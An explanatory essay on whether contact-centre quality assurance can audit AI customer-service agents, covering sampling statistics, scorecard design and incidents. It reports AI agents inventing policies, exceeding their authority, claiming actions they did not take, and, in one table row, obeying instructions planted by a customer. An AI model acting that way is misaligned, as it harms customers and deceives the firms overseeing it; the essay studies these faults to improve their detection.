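# Whether contact-centre quality assurance can audit AI agents at scale

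## What contact-centre quality assurance is, and the case for using it on AI agents

Contact-centre quality assurance (QA) is a firm's routine scoring of its customer conversations against a set standard. A contact centre is the department or outside company that answers a business's customers by phone, chat and email. Managers cannot listen in on every call, so reviewers play back recordings of some, fill in a form about each, and pass the results to the person who took the call and their managers.

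Firms now also use AI agents to answer customers. These agents are built on a language model and can make changes to customers' accounts as well as talk. Some sellers of contact-centre software propose checking them in the same way as staff. Smith's *Building Trust in AI Agents*, a post on the blog of one such seller, Webex, presents this as the next stage of contact-centre quality management. Whether such checks could serve as an audit at the volumes AI agents handle depends a good deal on what the checks involve.

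### One call through a QA programme

Suppose a customer phones her broadband company because it charged her £40 twice, and a human agent (a member of the contact centre's staff) refunds one payment.

The company very probably has a recording. In ContactBabel's *Quality & Recording* (2026), a survey of 207 US contact-centre managers, 96% of respondents recorded calls, and 72% of those recorded every call. In the research firm's British survey of 215 managers, *Quality & Call Recording* (2026), the corresponding figures were 96% and 67%. ContactBabel describes a repeating cycle of recording, scoring, coaching, reporting and improvement.

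A call must be selected before it can be reviewed, and reviewers traditionally check under 5% of calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). Even when software makes the selection, the reviewer can keep some say over which calls are reviewed. Under the procedure in *Evaluating an Interaction*, part of NICE's manual for a QA product, the software sends the reviewer a call that matches certain filters. The reviewer can swap it for another that matches the same filters, or delete the task without having to give a reason, in which case no new call arrives.

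The reviewer then plays the call and fills in the scorecard, a form whose answers determine the score. Two typical questions, from Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, are whether the agent greeted the customer and whether they acknowledged her concern. Questions often carry different weights, and a critical error, such as refunding the wrong person, fails the call regardless of the other answers. NICE also offers a collaborative version in which the human agent scores the same call on the same form.

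Next the human agent sees the score and accepts or disputes it. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues point out that scores affect pay and promotion, so agents have reason to dispute them. Some complain that the reviewer misjudged the call. Others object to the choice of call, and Mitchell (2026), in *17 Contact Center Quality Assurance Best Practices for 2026*, quotes the standard complaint: "You just happened to choose the one call I did that!" This objection can be fair even when the call was scored correctly. Webex's *The Quality Intelligence Revolution* lists settling disputes, along with reviewing, scoring and spreadsheet upkeep, among tasks that together take dozens of staff hours a week.

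Once the score is final, a supervisor uses it for coaching. If the human agent refunded the money but never explained why the double charge had happened, the supervisor might replay that part of the call and work out a better answer. Staff seem to value this feedback when they get it. The Star-Telegram's *Survey finds 81% of customer support agents say most conversations are never reviewed* reports that 79% of 500 support agents surveyed by the vendor Solidroad found QA feedback helpful, though 81% said most of their conversations were never reviewed.

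Finally, managers combine the scores in reports by person, team and month, and look for recurring errors. Managers rate this step lowest. Among the US managers in ContactBabel's survey, 65% called QA very effective for evaluating staff and finding what training they need. Only 12% called it very effective for giving insight to the rest of the organisation, and 40% called it ineffective for that purpose.

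### Who does the checking

The fullest figures on staffing and frequency come from *Contact Center Quality Assurance* (2022) by COPC, a consultancy that writes standards for contact centres and certifies firms against them. COPC surveyed more than 900 executives about their own firms' practice between September and December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT.

Of these executives, 92% said their organisation had a QA programme. 58% said it covered only channels with human staff, and 34% said it also covered self-service technology. So about a third of their organisations were already applying some form of QA to machines, though simpler ones than today's.

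In 52% of firms, supervisors or team leaders shared the monitoring with an independent quality team, meaning one within the same company but separate from the team that takes the calls. An internal quality team did the work alone in 32% of firms, supervisors alone in 14%, and an external team in 2%. Recordings were used in 95% of firms. In about half, monitors also sat beside staff during calls, and in about half they listened in live from elsewhere.

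Most firms (58%) monitored each human agent weekly, and another 30% did so monthly. Two thirds checked new staff more often than experienced staff. Weekly monitoring can mean scoring one or two calls out of hundreds, possibly because QA teams are small. A typical outsourced contact centre had two QA staff and six team leaders for every 100 people answering customers.

COPC also asked firms how they gave human agents their QA results. It reports that 68% told agents in person when they failed, and 48% did so when they passed. But its commentary says that agents who fail get no in-person feedback more than half of the time, which seems inconsistent with the 68%. Either way, a fair amount of QA feedback is given only by email or as a score on a screen.

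In ContactBabel's UK survey of early 2026, a newer source on staffing, 78% of respondents from large operations had a dedicated quality team evaluating calls. The weekly monitoring figure is five years old and should be cited with its date.

### AI agents, and the words for checking them

An AI agent could replace the member of staff on the broadband call. The agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that produces more text in reply to what it receives. The model cannot refund anything without the code around it, called the harness. The harness gives the model the customer's words, the company's instructions and perhaps the billing history. It also controls which tools the model can use and who or what checks its actions.

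The model acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests, for instance to refund £40 to a given account number. The harness passes this request to the billing system and returns the result, success or error, to the model, which then writes its next sentence to the customer.

A conversation with an AI agent can produce two records, a transcript and an action log. The transcript records what the customer and agent said, including statements such as "I've refunded the second payment." The action log records the tools the agent used, with the inputs and results of each. For a refund, these would include the account number, the amount and the billing system's response. Firms get similar records of human agents' work when they capture screens along with audio, which 41% of firms in COPC's survey did.

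Corrections to an AI agent also apply more widely than coaching, which a supervisor gives to one person at a time. When engineers change the agent's instructions, tools or harness, the change applies to every later conversation, whether or not it is an improvement.

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores a conversation or an agent's work. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at Observe.AI, a QA software company, tested one on calls taken by human agents. Their judge receives a transcript and a scorecard question, then returns yes or no, a confidence score from 0 to 100, and coaching notes on what went well and what to improve. The same set-up could also be used on transcripts of AI agents' calls.

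A check by a person or a model can miss faulty conversations or flag sound ones, and each kind of error has its own measure. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations contain a fault, and a check flags 8 of those 10 as well as 9 of the 90 sound conversations. Its sensitivity, the share of faulty conversations it flags, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of sound conversations it flags, is 10%, even though 9 of its 17 flags are mistaken. Neither measure is much use alone, since a check that flagged everything would have perfect sensitivity. To calculate either one, firms must already know which conversations are faulty, so they need a reference set of conversations with agreed correct scores.

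### How much customer contact AI agents handle

Airbnb said with its third-quarter 2026 results that about 40% of support issues were settled without a human agent, according to 凤凰网's *Airbnb三季度营收49亿美元同比增19%，新增120亿美元回购授权* (2026), a Chinese news report. Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) carries the same figure from analysts at Raymond James, who put the previous quarter at 33%. Airbnb is counting its own successes, but this is still one of the firmer numbers because a listed company published it alongside its accounts. The analysts' 40% is also a share of all support issues, including those the AI never attempted.

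Figures for the whole industry are less certain. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, surveyed 6,500 service staff for a report published in late 2025. They estimated that AI was handling 30% of cases and would handle half by 2027. Salesforce's *State of Service* (2026), a later survey of 3,075 staff, found that 66% of service organisations were using AI that can take actions, up from 39% a year before. The highest figure is from the chief executive of Zendesk, a service-software company, who said in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026) that AI agents resolve 80 to 90% of support interactions at its most advanced customers.

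Reported resolution rates depend on who decides that an issue is resolved. Zendesk bills for a resolution only if the conversation stays closed for 72 hours and an AI evaluation confirms that the agent dealt with the problem, so an automated check already determines what some firms pay. Customers report lower rates. *The future of service is the story of now* (Deloitte Digital, 2026) found that consumers who had used self-service in the previous year said it resolved their issues less than a third of the time. Self-service includes more than AI agents, so this does not refute the Airbnb or Zendesk figures, but it is a reason to treat "resolved" with some care.

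AI agents are likely to handle more conversations because their price is low. Deloitte Digital puts the average cost of a contact handled by a person at $7.80, while Zendesk's new plan starts at 99 cents per resolved conversation. The gap is wide, although Zendesk's price excludes the buyer's costs of running and checking the system.

### QA, compliance monitoring and audit

People in the trade use "audit" loosely. Webex's article, for example, uses "manual audit" for a supervisor's ordinary scoring of calls. Three activities need separating, though all may start from the same recording.

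In QA, a firm checks its own work to improve it. The reviewer of the broadband call wants to know how well the agent served the customer and what could have gone better.

Compliance monitoring checks whether agents follow the law and the firm's own rules, such as confirming a caller's identity before opening her account. In ContactBabel's UK survey, 64% of respondents from large operations had a compliance team evaluating calls. An agent can follow every rule and still leave the customer with the wrong bill. ContactBabel warns firms not to confuse compliance with customer satisfaction, because following a process does not by itself please customers.

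An audit gives independent assurance to people who must decide whether to rely on a company's claim. For example, an auditor might test the claim that the company refunds double charges correctly, and report to its board, a regulator or a business client. An internal quality team may not be independent enough to give that assurance, however careful its work is.

### The argument for transfer

The case for using QA to audit AI agents starts with the reviewers, scorecards and recordings that firms already have, and the software that increasingly scores conversations too. *Too Much, Too Little, Too Late* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the industry's move from checking a random 2% of calls to vendors' promises to analyse all of them. If firms can use these resources to assess their staff, it seems natural to expect that they can use them to assess AI agents too. The full argument needs six premises.

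1. Somebody reads enough conversations to find the faults that matter.
2. The scorecard asks about the faults that AI agents make.
3. The record in front of the scorer shows those faults.
4. Different scorers, given the same conversation, agree.
5. Software can do the same job for every conversation.
6. The result reaches someone independent who can act on it.

If all six premises hold, a firm's QA programme can audit its AI agents at scale. The first four are modest, since they describe what a good QA programme for human agents already aims to do. Sales material relies mostly on the fifth. Webex, for example, says that scoring every interaction turns compliance "from a sampling exercise into genuine governance". The fifth could also make up for a failure of the first, because if software scored every conversation as well as a careful reviewer would, it would matter much less how few conversations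 the reviewers read. It could not make up for a scorecard with the wrong questions or a record with the crucial part missing.

In the broadband refund example, the AI agent might credit the £40 to a stranger's account and tell the customer that all is well. For QA to catch this, someone has to read the conversation and score it on a form with a question that a misdirected refund would fail. The reviewer also has to see the account number, which the customer never hears. A second reviewer should fail the conversation too, or the score depends on who reviewed it. If software takes over the scoring, it has to give the same result for this conversation and thousands of similar ones. The failed score then has to reach someone outside the service team who can make the company fix the agent and pay the customer back.

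## Sampling: how many conversations must be read to find a fault

A reviewer can fail the misdirected refund only if she opens that conversation, and reviewers open few. Gartner's *Evaluate 100% of Service Interactions With Auto QA* puts manual review at 2% to 5% of the conversations that staff handle. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, is arguing for automated scoring, but official rules suggest rates at least as low. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, requires the contractors who answer phone questions from doctors and hospitals to score five calls a month for each staff member. Someone who takes 30 calls a day handles over 600 a month, so five is under 1%.

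Whether reviewers find a fault depends mostly on how many conversations they read and how they choose them, and less on the percentage reviewed.

### How firms choose conversations

In COPC's survey, 63% of firms chose conversations at random and 25% let the reviewer choose. The other 12% used other methods, such as a random sample supplemented with calls that target a known weakness. COPC's standard requires an unbiased method, and letting reviewers choose is unlikely to meet it. A reviewer with a quota may prefer short calls, and one who already thinks poorly of a colleague may look for that colleague's bad calls.

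Random selection gives every conversation the same chance of being read. CMS wants its five calls spread at random over days of the week, weeks of the month and reviewers. The resulting error rate is unbiased provided that the list of conversations is complete, but lists can have gaps. *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), by TIGTA, the inspectorate that oversees the US tax service, found that a system error had dropped about 41,000 recordings from the auditors' list. TIGTA's companion audit, *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), found that the service's own reports showed 635,684 outcome codes for 613,056 live chats.

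Even with a complete list of calls, unusual ones turn up in a random sample only as often as they occur. ContactBabel argues that most of the benefit of QA comes from the best and worst calls, and that a small random sample is unlikely to contain either.

Stratified selection divides the conversations into groups and samples each one, so that small groups are adequately represented. TIGTA drew 100 calls from the tax service's compliance lines and 100 from its account lines, out of 3.76 million recordings. Service fell short in 18 of the compliance calls and 34 of the account calls, or 26% of the sample. Account lines took 63% of all calls, however, so the overall rate was nearer 28%. TIGTA weighted the groups correctly when it estimated that about a million callers were badly served. The gap between the sample rate and the weighted rate is small here, but it can be large when a very small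 group has a high fault rate.

In triggered selection, reviewers read conversations that carry a warning sign, such as a complaint, a long silence or a large refund. ContactBabel describes supervisors who search for calls that meet set criteria and listen only to those. Jacobs prefers targeted and stratified review to purely random review, because a 2% random sample misses most of the rare calls that matter. Triggers find more faults per hour of reading, but they miss faults that produce no warning sign. The customer whose £40 went to a stranger has no reason to complain yet, because she has just heard that all is well. The error rate among triggered calls also can't be used to estimate the rate among all calls. A firm that wants to measure faults as well as find them needs a random sample too, and should report the two separately.

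### The chance of seeing at least one fault

Suppose that a fault occurs in a share p of conversations and that reviewers read n of them, chosen at random. Each conversation is free of the fault with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a human agent makes an error in 5% of her calls and a reviewer scores five calls a month, the chance that a month's sample contains an error is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Her record looks clean in roughly three months out of four. The chance of finding at least one error reaches 95% only after about 60 calls, which is a year of monitoring.

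For a 95% chance of finding a fault, the sample size n must satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The table shows the results for faults of different frequency. It allows half an hour to review each conversation, about the pace that *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports for people scoring AI agents' conversations.

| Fault occurs in | Conversations to read for a 95% chance of seeing it | Reviewing time |
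|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 15,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 150,000 hours |

Small samples have worked fairly well for checking human staff because human errors are common. In COPC's benchmarks from its certification work, between 2% and 14% of monitored transactions contain a critical error, depending on the kind of error. At those rates, reviewing 20 to 150 calls from across a team gives a 95% chance of finding one.

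The same arithmetic shows how common a fault could be when reviewers find none. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the sample needed is about 3/p. After n conversations without a fault, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications, for samples of more than 30. After 300 conversations without a fault, the true rate could still be 1 in 100. Any problem missing from TIGTA's 200 tax calls could still have affected about 1.5% of callers, or some 56,000 people.

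### A 2% sample of 500,000 conversations

Suppose an AI agent handles 500,000 conversations a month and the firm reads 10,000 of them, or 2%, which is a normal rate for human staff. A fault that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations affects about 50 customers a month, and the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The chance of including two or more, which might persuade someone that there is a pattern, is only 26%. A fault that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations affects about five customers a month, and the sample has a less than 10% chance of including any of them.

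These figures assume that a reviewer recognises the fault in every faulty conversation she reads. If she recognises it in only 80% of them, p in the formula becomes 0.8p, and the 63% falls to 55%.

Reviewing 10,000 conversations at half an hour each takes 5,000 hours, a month's work for about 40 people who each review for six hours a day. Routine scoring may well go faster, but even at ten minutes a conversation, the job would need 13 people for the month.

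An existing QA team could not do this. COPC's ratio is two QA staff to every 100 people answering customers, which gives an outsourced centre with 500 seats about ten. If each conversation takes half an hour, those ten can read about 2,500 a month. That is enough to score five calls from each of 500 human agents, but it gives only a 22% chance of seeing the fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations.

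### What a pooled sample can do

In one respect, AI agents are much easier to sample than people. After five error-free calls, a human agent's error rate could still be as high as 45% by the exact formula (five calls are too few for the rule of three). If reviewers read five calls from each of 500 people, managers get a good estimate of the department's average error rate but learn very little about any one person.

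When one AI agent takes all the calls, the same 2,500 conversations are all evidence about one system. If reviewers find no fault in them, the agent's true fault rate is probably below 3/2,500, or 0.12%. The total number of conversations hardly affects this limit, so a firm with 5 million a month needs no larger sample than one with 500,000.

TIGTA's tax audit shows roughly how much a modest pooled sample can establish. From 100 calls on each group of lines, its statistician estimated with 95% confidence that between 8% and 37% of callers to the compliance lines had poor service, as did between 21% and 48% of callers to the account lines. These ranges are wide, but 200 calls out of 3.76 million were enough to show that poor service was common.

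The first premise of the argument for transfer is that somebody reads enough conversations to find the faults that matter. This looks sound for common faults, because a team of ten has a good chance of seeing any fault that affects at least one conversation in a thousand. If only those faults mattered, reviewers could check an AI agent better than they have ever checked staff.

### Rare faults at high volume

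Rare faults matter more with an AI agent than with a human one because the AI agent handles far more conversations. A human agent who errs once in 10,000 calls would make that error about once in 16 months, while an AI agent with the same error rate would make it 50 times a month. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) argues that with a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could keep happening. It addresses this with importance sampling, in which testers draw outputs from a distribution where failures are more common, then reweight the results to recover the original rate. Because this method tests a model by generating new outputs, it does not help a reviewer with last month's recordings.

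An AI agent's faults also tend to repeat whenever the same situation comes up. Suppose the broadband company's agent credits the wrong account half the time when it refunds a customer who has two. If 1 in 5,000 conversations involves such a refund, the overall fault rate is 1 in 10,000, and a random sample of 10,000 conversations has a 63% chance of catching the fault. The company could instead pull out the hundred or so conversations a month in which the agent refunded customers with two accounts. Reading ten of those would take five hours and have about a 99.9% chance of revealing the fault.

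Repetition therefore helps reviewers a great deal, as long as they know where to look. They won't pull out the two-account conversations unless they already suspect that two accounts might cause problems.

Reviewers should read several conversations from each situation, because an AI agent may fail in the same situation only some of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites a test of Claude 2, an early model from Anthropic, on 328 prompts. Testers flagged four responses as harmful, and one of those four prompts produced the problem in about half of the responses they sampled.

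### Clustering and effective sample size

The formula for n assumes independent conversations. Conversations that share a cause, such as one afternoon's billing failure, resemble each other, so the tenth adds less information than the first. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of conversations in a cluster. The other term, ρ, is the intra-class correlation. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it is the proportion of the total variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent conversations that would carry the same information.

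If 10,000 conversations come in clusters of 25 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 2,900. Finding no faults in them would rule out fault rates above roughly 0.1%, compared with 0.03% under the plain rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cautions that using an effective sample size this way is only a first approximation. If conversations in a cluster always pass or fail together, each cluster counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out.

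The loss can be large with language models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people the models mention in their answers, collected 2,400 responses by running each prompt about 20 times. With a ρ of 0.258, those responses carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

Whether a firm needs this correction depends on how it samples. If it draws conversations one by one from the whole month, the plain formula holds for that month's fault rate, however much the faults cluster. Clustering is a problem when reviewers take all their conversations from one afternoon or one queue, or when testers try the agent on variations of a few scripts. It is also a problem when a firm uses last month's sample to predict next month. A price rise or a product recall could create situations that did not arise last month, and reading more of last month's conversations would not show how the agent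 handles them.

### Provoked faults and stale samples

Customers can also cause faults on purpose. Someone who discovers wording that gets an undeserved refund out of an AI agent can use it again and post it online. The fault's frequency then rises from almost zero to a level that depends on how many people use the wording. The rule of three does not apply here because it requires independent events and a constant probability, as the textbook extract O'Reilly's *Case Summary* sets out. Human agents can be tricked too, but a caller who has fooled one will probably reach a different one next time.

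The firm changes the probabilities whenever it updates the agent's model or instructions. If reviewers read 10,000 conversations over four weeks and find no fault, that suggests a rate below 0.03%, or at most 150 conversations a month. But if the firm rewrote the agent's instructions at the end of the third week, only the last 2,500 conversations came from the current agent, so its limit is 0.12%, or 600 conversations a month. The older conversations are probably still some evidence, since a small change in wording may leave most behaviour the same. But small changes can have unexpected effects, and reviewers can only find out how much of the old evidence still applies by reading new conversations.

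Reviewers may also have seen only some of the kinds of fault an agent can produce. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) try to bound the chance that the next output contains a previously unseen kind of failure. They start from I. J. Good's 1953 estimator, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If reviewers found 12 kinds of fault exactly once each in 10,000 conversations, the estimate would be 12/10,000, or 0.12%. At that rate, an agent handling 500,000 conversations a month would have about 600 with unfamiliar kinds of fault.

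Li and colleagues' method produces an upper limit on this chance. Testers can check the limit after every conversation and stop as soon as it is low enough, whereas an ordinary confidence limit loses its guarantee if they do this. On records of coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than simpler estimates. However, its guarantee applies only if the system is fixed and the mix of tasks either stays the same or changes in a known way, so testers would have to start again after each update to the system.

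### What to sample in place of people

Most QA rules set the amount of monitoring per person. COPC's standard requires firms to monitor each human agent at least once a month. CMS's rule, applied literally to one AI agent, would require monitoring five conversations a month out of 500,000. Gartner's *A New Way to QA* (2024) describes reviewing a set number of calls per person as too narrow to yield much insight, even for human staff.

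COPC's second requirement, to monitor each agent on each type of transaction at least once a quarter, carries over better. For an AI agent, the type of transaction could become the main unit of sampling. TIGTA's auditors did something similar in their chat audit. They assessed the tax service's live chats by reading transcripts from 40 selected members of staff, but for its automated chatbot they examined answers instead. They listed 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions where the chatbot gave too little information or failed to recognise what the user had typed.

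Auditors can check a preprogrammed chatbot's answers one by one. An AI agent built on a language model composes new answers each time, so reviewers have to group its conversations by situation, including what the customer wants, anything unusual about the account and what the agent did about it.

They also need to separate versions of the agent, counting a change to the harness as a new version because it too can affect how well the agent follows the rules. "Each version in each situation" could then reasonably replace "each human agent monthly".

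This also takes a lot of reviewers' time. To catch faults that affect 1 in 20 conversations, they must read 59 conversations in each situation, or 1,180 per version if there are 20 situations. A team of ten would need about two working weeks. To catch faults that affect 1 in 100, the same team would need 50 working days. If the firm updates its agent every week, the reviewers cannot finish either job before the next version arrives.

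The firm can save some of this effort by reading more conversations about refunds and fewer about opening hours. It can also do part of the checking before release. Li and colleagues mention a proposal to run each candidate model on a stream of user interactions and look for misbehaviour, which would let a firm try the new version on situations that have caused trouble before. But old conversations are an imperfect test, because everything the customer said after her first message was a reply to the previous version.

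## Scorecards: whether the form asks about the faults AI agents make

A reviewer who opens a conversation containing a fault may still pass it, because she mostly marks what the scorecard covers. The second premise of the argument for transfer is that the scorecard covers the faults AI agents make. Firms designed most scorecards for people, who can be curt, skip the security questions or forget to call back. AI agents are rarely rude, but they can make up a refund rule and explain it politely.

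### How answers become a score

Most scorecard items are either yes/no or graded. A yes/no item might ask whether the agent confirmed the caller's identity, and a graded one might give up to 20 points for a clear explanation. Managers decide how much each item counts. An AWS announcement, *Amazon Connect Customer now supports points-based scoring in performance evaluations* (2026), describes an example form that gives 40 points for solving the problem, 20 for compliance and 10 for a good greeting. Amazon's contact-centre software also offers percentage weights, which must total 100%.

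Some forms weight whole groups of questions. In Genesys' *Evaluation form weights*, a help page from another software seller, the score is

(w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …) ÷ (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …),

where e is the points earned in a group, p is the points possible and w is the group's weight. A question that the reviewer marks "not applicable" drops out of both the top and the bottom. This is sensible for a refund question on a call without a refund, but it can hide a fault. If an AI agent should have transferred a customer and didn't, the reviewer may mark "Did the agent follow the transfer procedure?" as not applicable, and the score won't suffer.

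Good answers can make up for bad ones in any weighted score, so firms use automatic-fail items to prevent this. AWS says that in Amazon's software, a failing answer to one of these items sets the earned points for a section or the whole form to zero and leaves the possible points unchanged.

### Critical errors and COPC's benchmarks

In a training manual for contact-centre managers, COPC (2024) advises firms to start with critical errors when they design a form. COPC sorts these errors into three categories:

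- **Customer critical errors** do serious harm to the customer's experience. The examples in COPC's *Customer Critical Error* include wrong information, an unresolved issue, rudeness and a broken promise.
- **Compliance critical errors** break a law, a regulation or the firm's own policy. COPC's *Compliance Critical Error* lists privacy violations, departures from a required script and misleading statements about prices or policies.
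- **Business critical errors** cause unnecessary cost or lost revenue, according to COPC's *Business Critical Error*.

One mistake can belong to more than one category. If the broadband company's agent refunds £40 to a stranger, the customer still doesn't have the money and the company may have to pay twice.

COPC's standard requires firms to measure the three categories separately, for digital channels as well as human ones. In the 2022 survey, COPC found that 74% of firms measured all three.

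In COPC's benchmarks, 90% of monitored transactions had no customer critical error, 98% had no compliance critical error and 86% had no business critical error. (The survey report prints the categories and the figures separately, so this pairing assumes they are in the same order.) These are averages of what firms achieved, so they allow a fair comparison between AI agents and human staff but don't establish how many errors a firm should tolerate. At the 98% rate, either would still make compliance critical errors in 10,000 of 500,000 conversations a month. CMS set a looser target on an old Medicare scorecard, where it expected at least 90% of monitored calls to pass the privacy item.

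### One call, scored

Suppose the customer with the double charge of £40 reaches an AI agent. The agent greets her, checks her identity and refunds the second payment to the right account. She asks whether the company will cover the £12 overdraft fee that the double charge caused. The agent apologises at some length and tells her that company policy rules this out, but the company does cover bank fees caused by its own billing errors. She thanks the agent and hangs up.

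| Item | Points possible | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Greeted the customer and named the company (yes/no) | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed her identity before opening the account (yes/no; "no" fails the call) | 20 | 20 |
| Resolved the problem she called about (yes/no) | 40 | 40 |
| Spoke clearly and showed understanding (graded) | 20 | 15 |
| Offered further help (yes/no) | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **95** |

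The agent loses five points for a wordy apology but none for inventing a policy that cost the customer £12, so the call scores 95. If the form had an automatic-fail item on accurate information, a reviewer who knew the policy on bank fees would score the call 0. A reviewer who didn't know it would probably still give 95.

The identity item shows why some items are automatic fails. If the agent had skipped the check and lost only the item's 20 points, the call would still have scored 75.

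### Seven faults and the items that might catch them

Under CMS's *Medicare Contractor Beneficiary and Provider Communications Manual* (2015), reviewers monitor calls for accuracy, completeness, privacy and professionalism. These headings and COPC's examples give a fair idea of what a typical form covers. The table shows whether such a form covers seven faults an AI agent might make at the broadband company.

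| Fault | Example | Does a typical item ask about it? | Could a reviewer recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented policy | Says the company never covers bank fees | Yes, under accuracy | Only if she knows the policy or looks it up |
| Wrong date or money arithmetic | Says a 14-day return period has ended on day 13 | Only under general accuracy | Yes, if she redoes the sum |
| Action beyond authority | Gives a £400 credit when its limit is £50 | Partly, as a cost to the business | If she knows the limit and can see the credit |
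| Disclosure to the wrong person | Reads out an address to a caller who failed the security check | Yes, often as a critical error | If she can see how the check went |
| Obeying instructions planted by a customer | Gives a discount because a customer's message contains a fake company instruction | No | Usually, if the instruction is in the chat |
| Failure to hand over to a person | Keeps repeating itself to a customer who needs a specialist | Sometimes | Usually |
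| Different answers to the same question | Tells one customer that returns take 14 days and another 30 | No | Not from one conversation |

A general accuracy item covers more of these faults than might be expected, but how well it works depends heavily on what the reviewer knows. Hand-overs get less attention than accuracy. In COPC's survey, only 41% of firms measured whether agents escalated the right cases.

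A form written for AI agents can be worse than one written for people. The six questions on the example form in AWS's *Performance evaluations of self-service interactions in Amazon Connect* cover whether the AI agent avoided a transfer, whether the customer had at least one need met, her sentiment, her frustration, whether the agent misunderstood her and whether it was rude. None covers whether what the agent said was true or whether it had the authority to do what it did, so the broadband agent with the invented policy would probably pass on all six.

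The transfer question may even reward a fault. It appears under the heading "Self-service success", so an agent that fails to transfer a customer it can't help gets the better answer.

### Three incidents

A real incident tests a form more fairly than an invented call. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but a link in the same reply led to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its procedure and ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02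 with interest and fees. The airline didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model, but a language model can easily make the same error.

This conversation would have failed an accuracy item, and the reviewer could have found the evidence with one click. It would presumably have passed items on greeting and tone. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and a human agent quoted about $380 for each flight. The tribunal saw no evidence that the agent explained whether customers could claim after travelling. That call might also have failed a completeness item, though it isn't clear that Moffatt asked about this.

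In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, found that switching devices logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a support bot called "Sam" told them by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes an email calling the limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature". There was no such policy, and the company was investigating a bug. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, and a co-founder apologised.

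An accuracy item also applies to the Cursor case, but it is harder to answer. A reviewer at Air Canada could have found a page that contradicted the chatbot. A reviewer at Cursor would have found no such policy, and would probably have had to ask a colleague whether it was false or just very new. An item on whether the bot had identified itself as automated would have been much easier to mark, since some users complained that it had not.

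Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the 2026 incident. An AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram sent password-reset links to email addresses that didn't belong to the accounts, which let strangers into some of them. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and which Meta discovered on 31 May. Meta calls its figure for Nebraska an upper bound, so the total of 20,225 is probably one too.

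Ordinary forms cover this incident best of the three, because identity checks are a standard item and skipping one is often an automatic fail. Meta maintains that the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code that should have compared the two addresses. This makes no difference to the score, since a stranger could get the link either way. But the conversation may have looked like a routine request and reply, and a reviewer could have failed it only if the record she saw also showed the address on file.

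### Right outcome, wrong process

Resolving the problem earns the most points in both Amazon's example and the broadband form. Two studies from 2026 suggest that scoring this item can leave many faults undetected.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) on τ-bench, in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. Each agent has tools and a written policy, and τ-bench mainly checks whether it reached the right result. Each model attempted each task four times. An LLM judge then checked each run on further points, including whether the agent had stated the policy correctly, reported the data correctly, taken only permitted actions and done what it claimed to have done. The researchers called a run a "corrupt success" if it passed the original test but failed any of six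 such checks.

About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, as were 78% of Mistral's in the airline tasks. In the shop tasks, the stricter scoring cut Mistral's success rate from 68% to 16% and Kimi's from 61% to 27%, which put Kimi ahead of Mistral. The researchers themselves read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of each model's cases.

The judge also gave all three models perfect scores for tone, for using the right customer's account and for protecting personal data, all of which carry a lot of weight on forms for human staff. The simulated customers had no particular reason to impersonate anyone, so the privacy result doesn't rule out an incident like Meta's. Still, it looks as if many questions on a form written for people would cover things that AI agents seldom get wrong.

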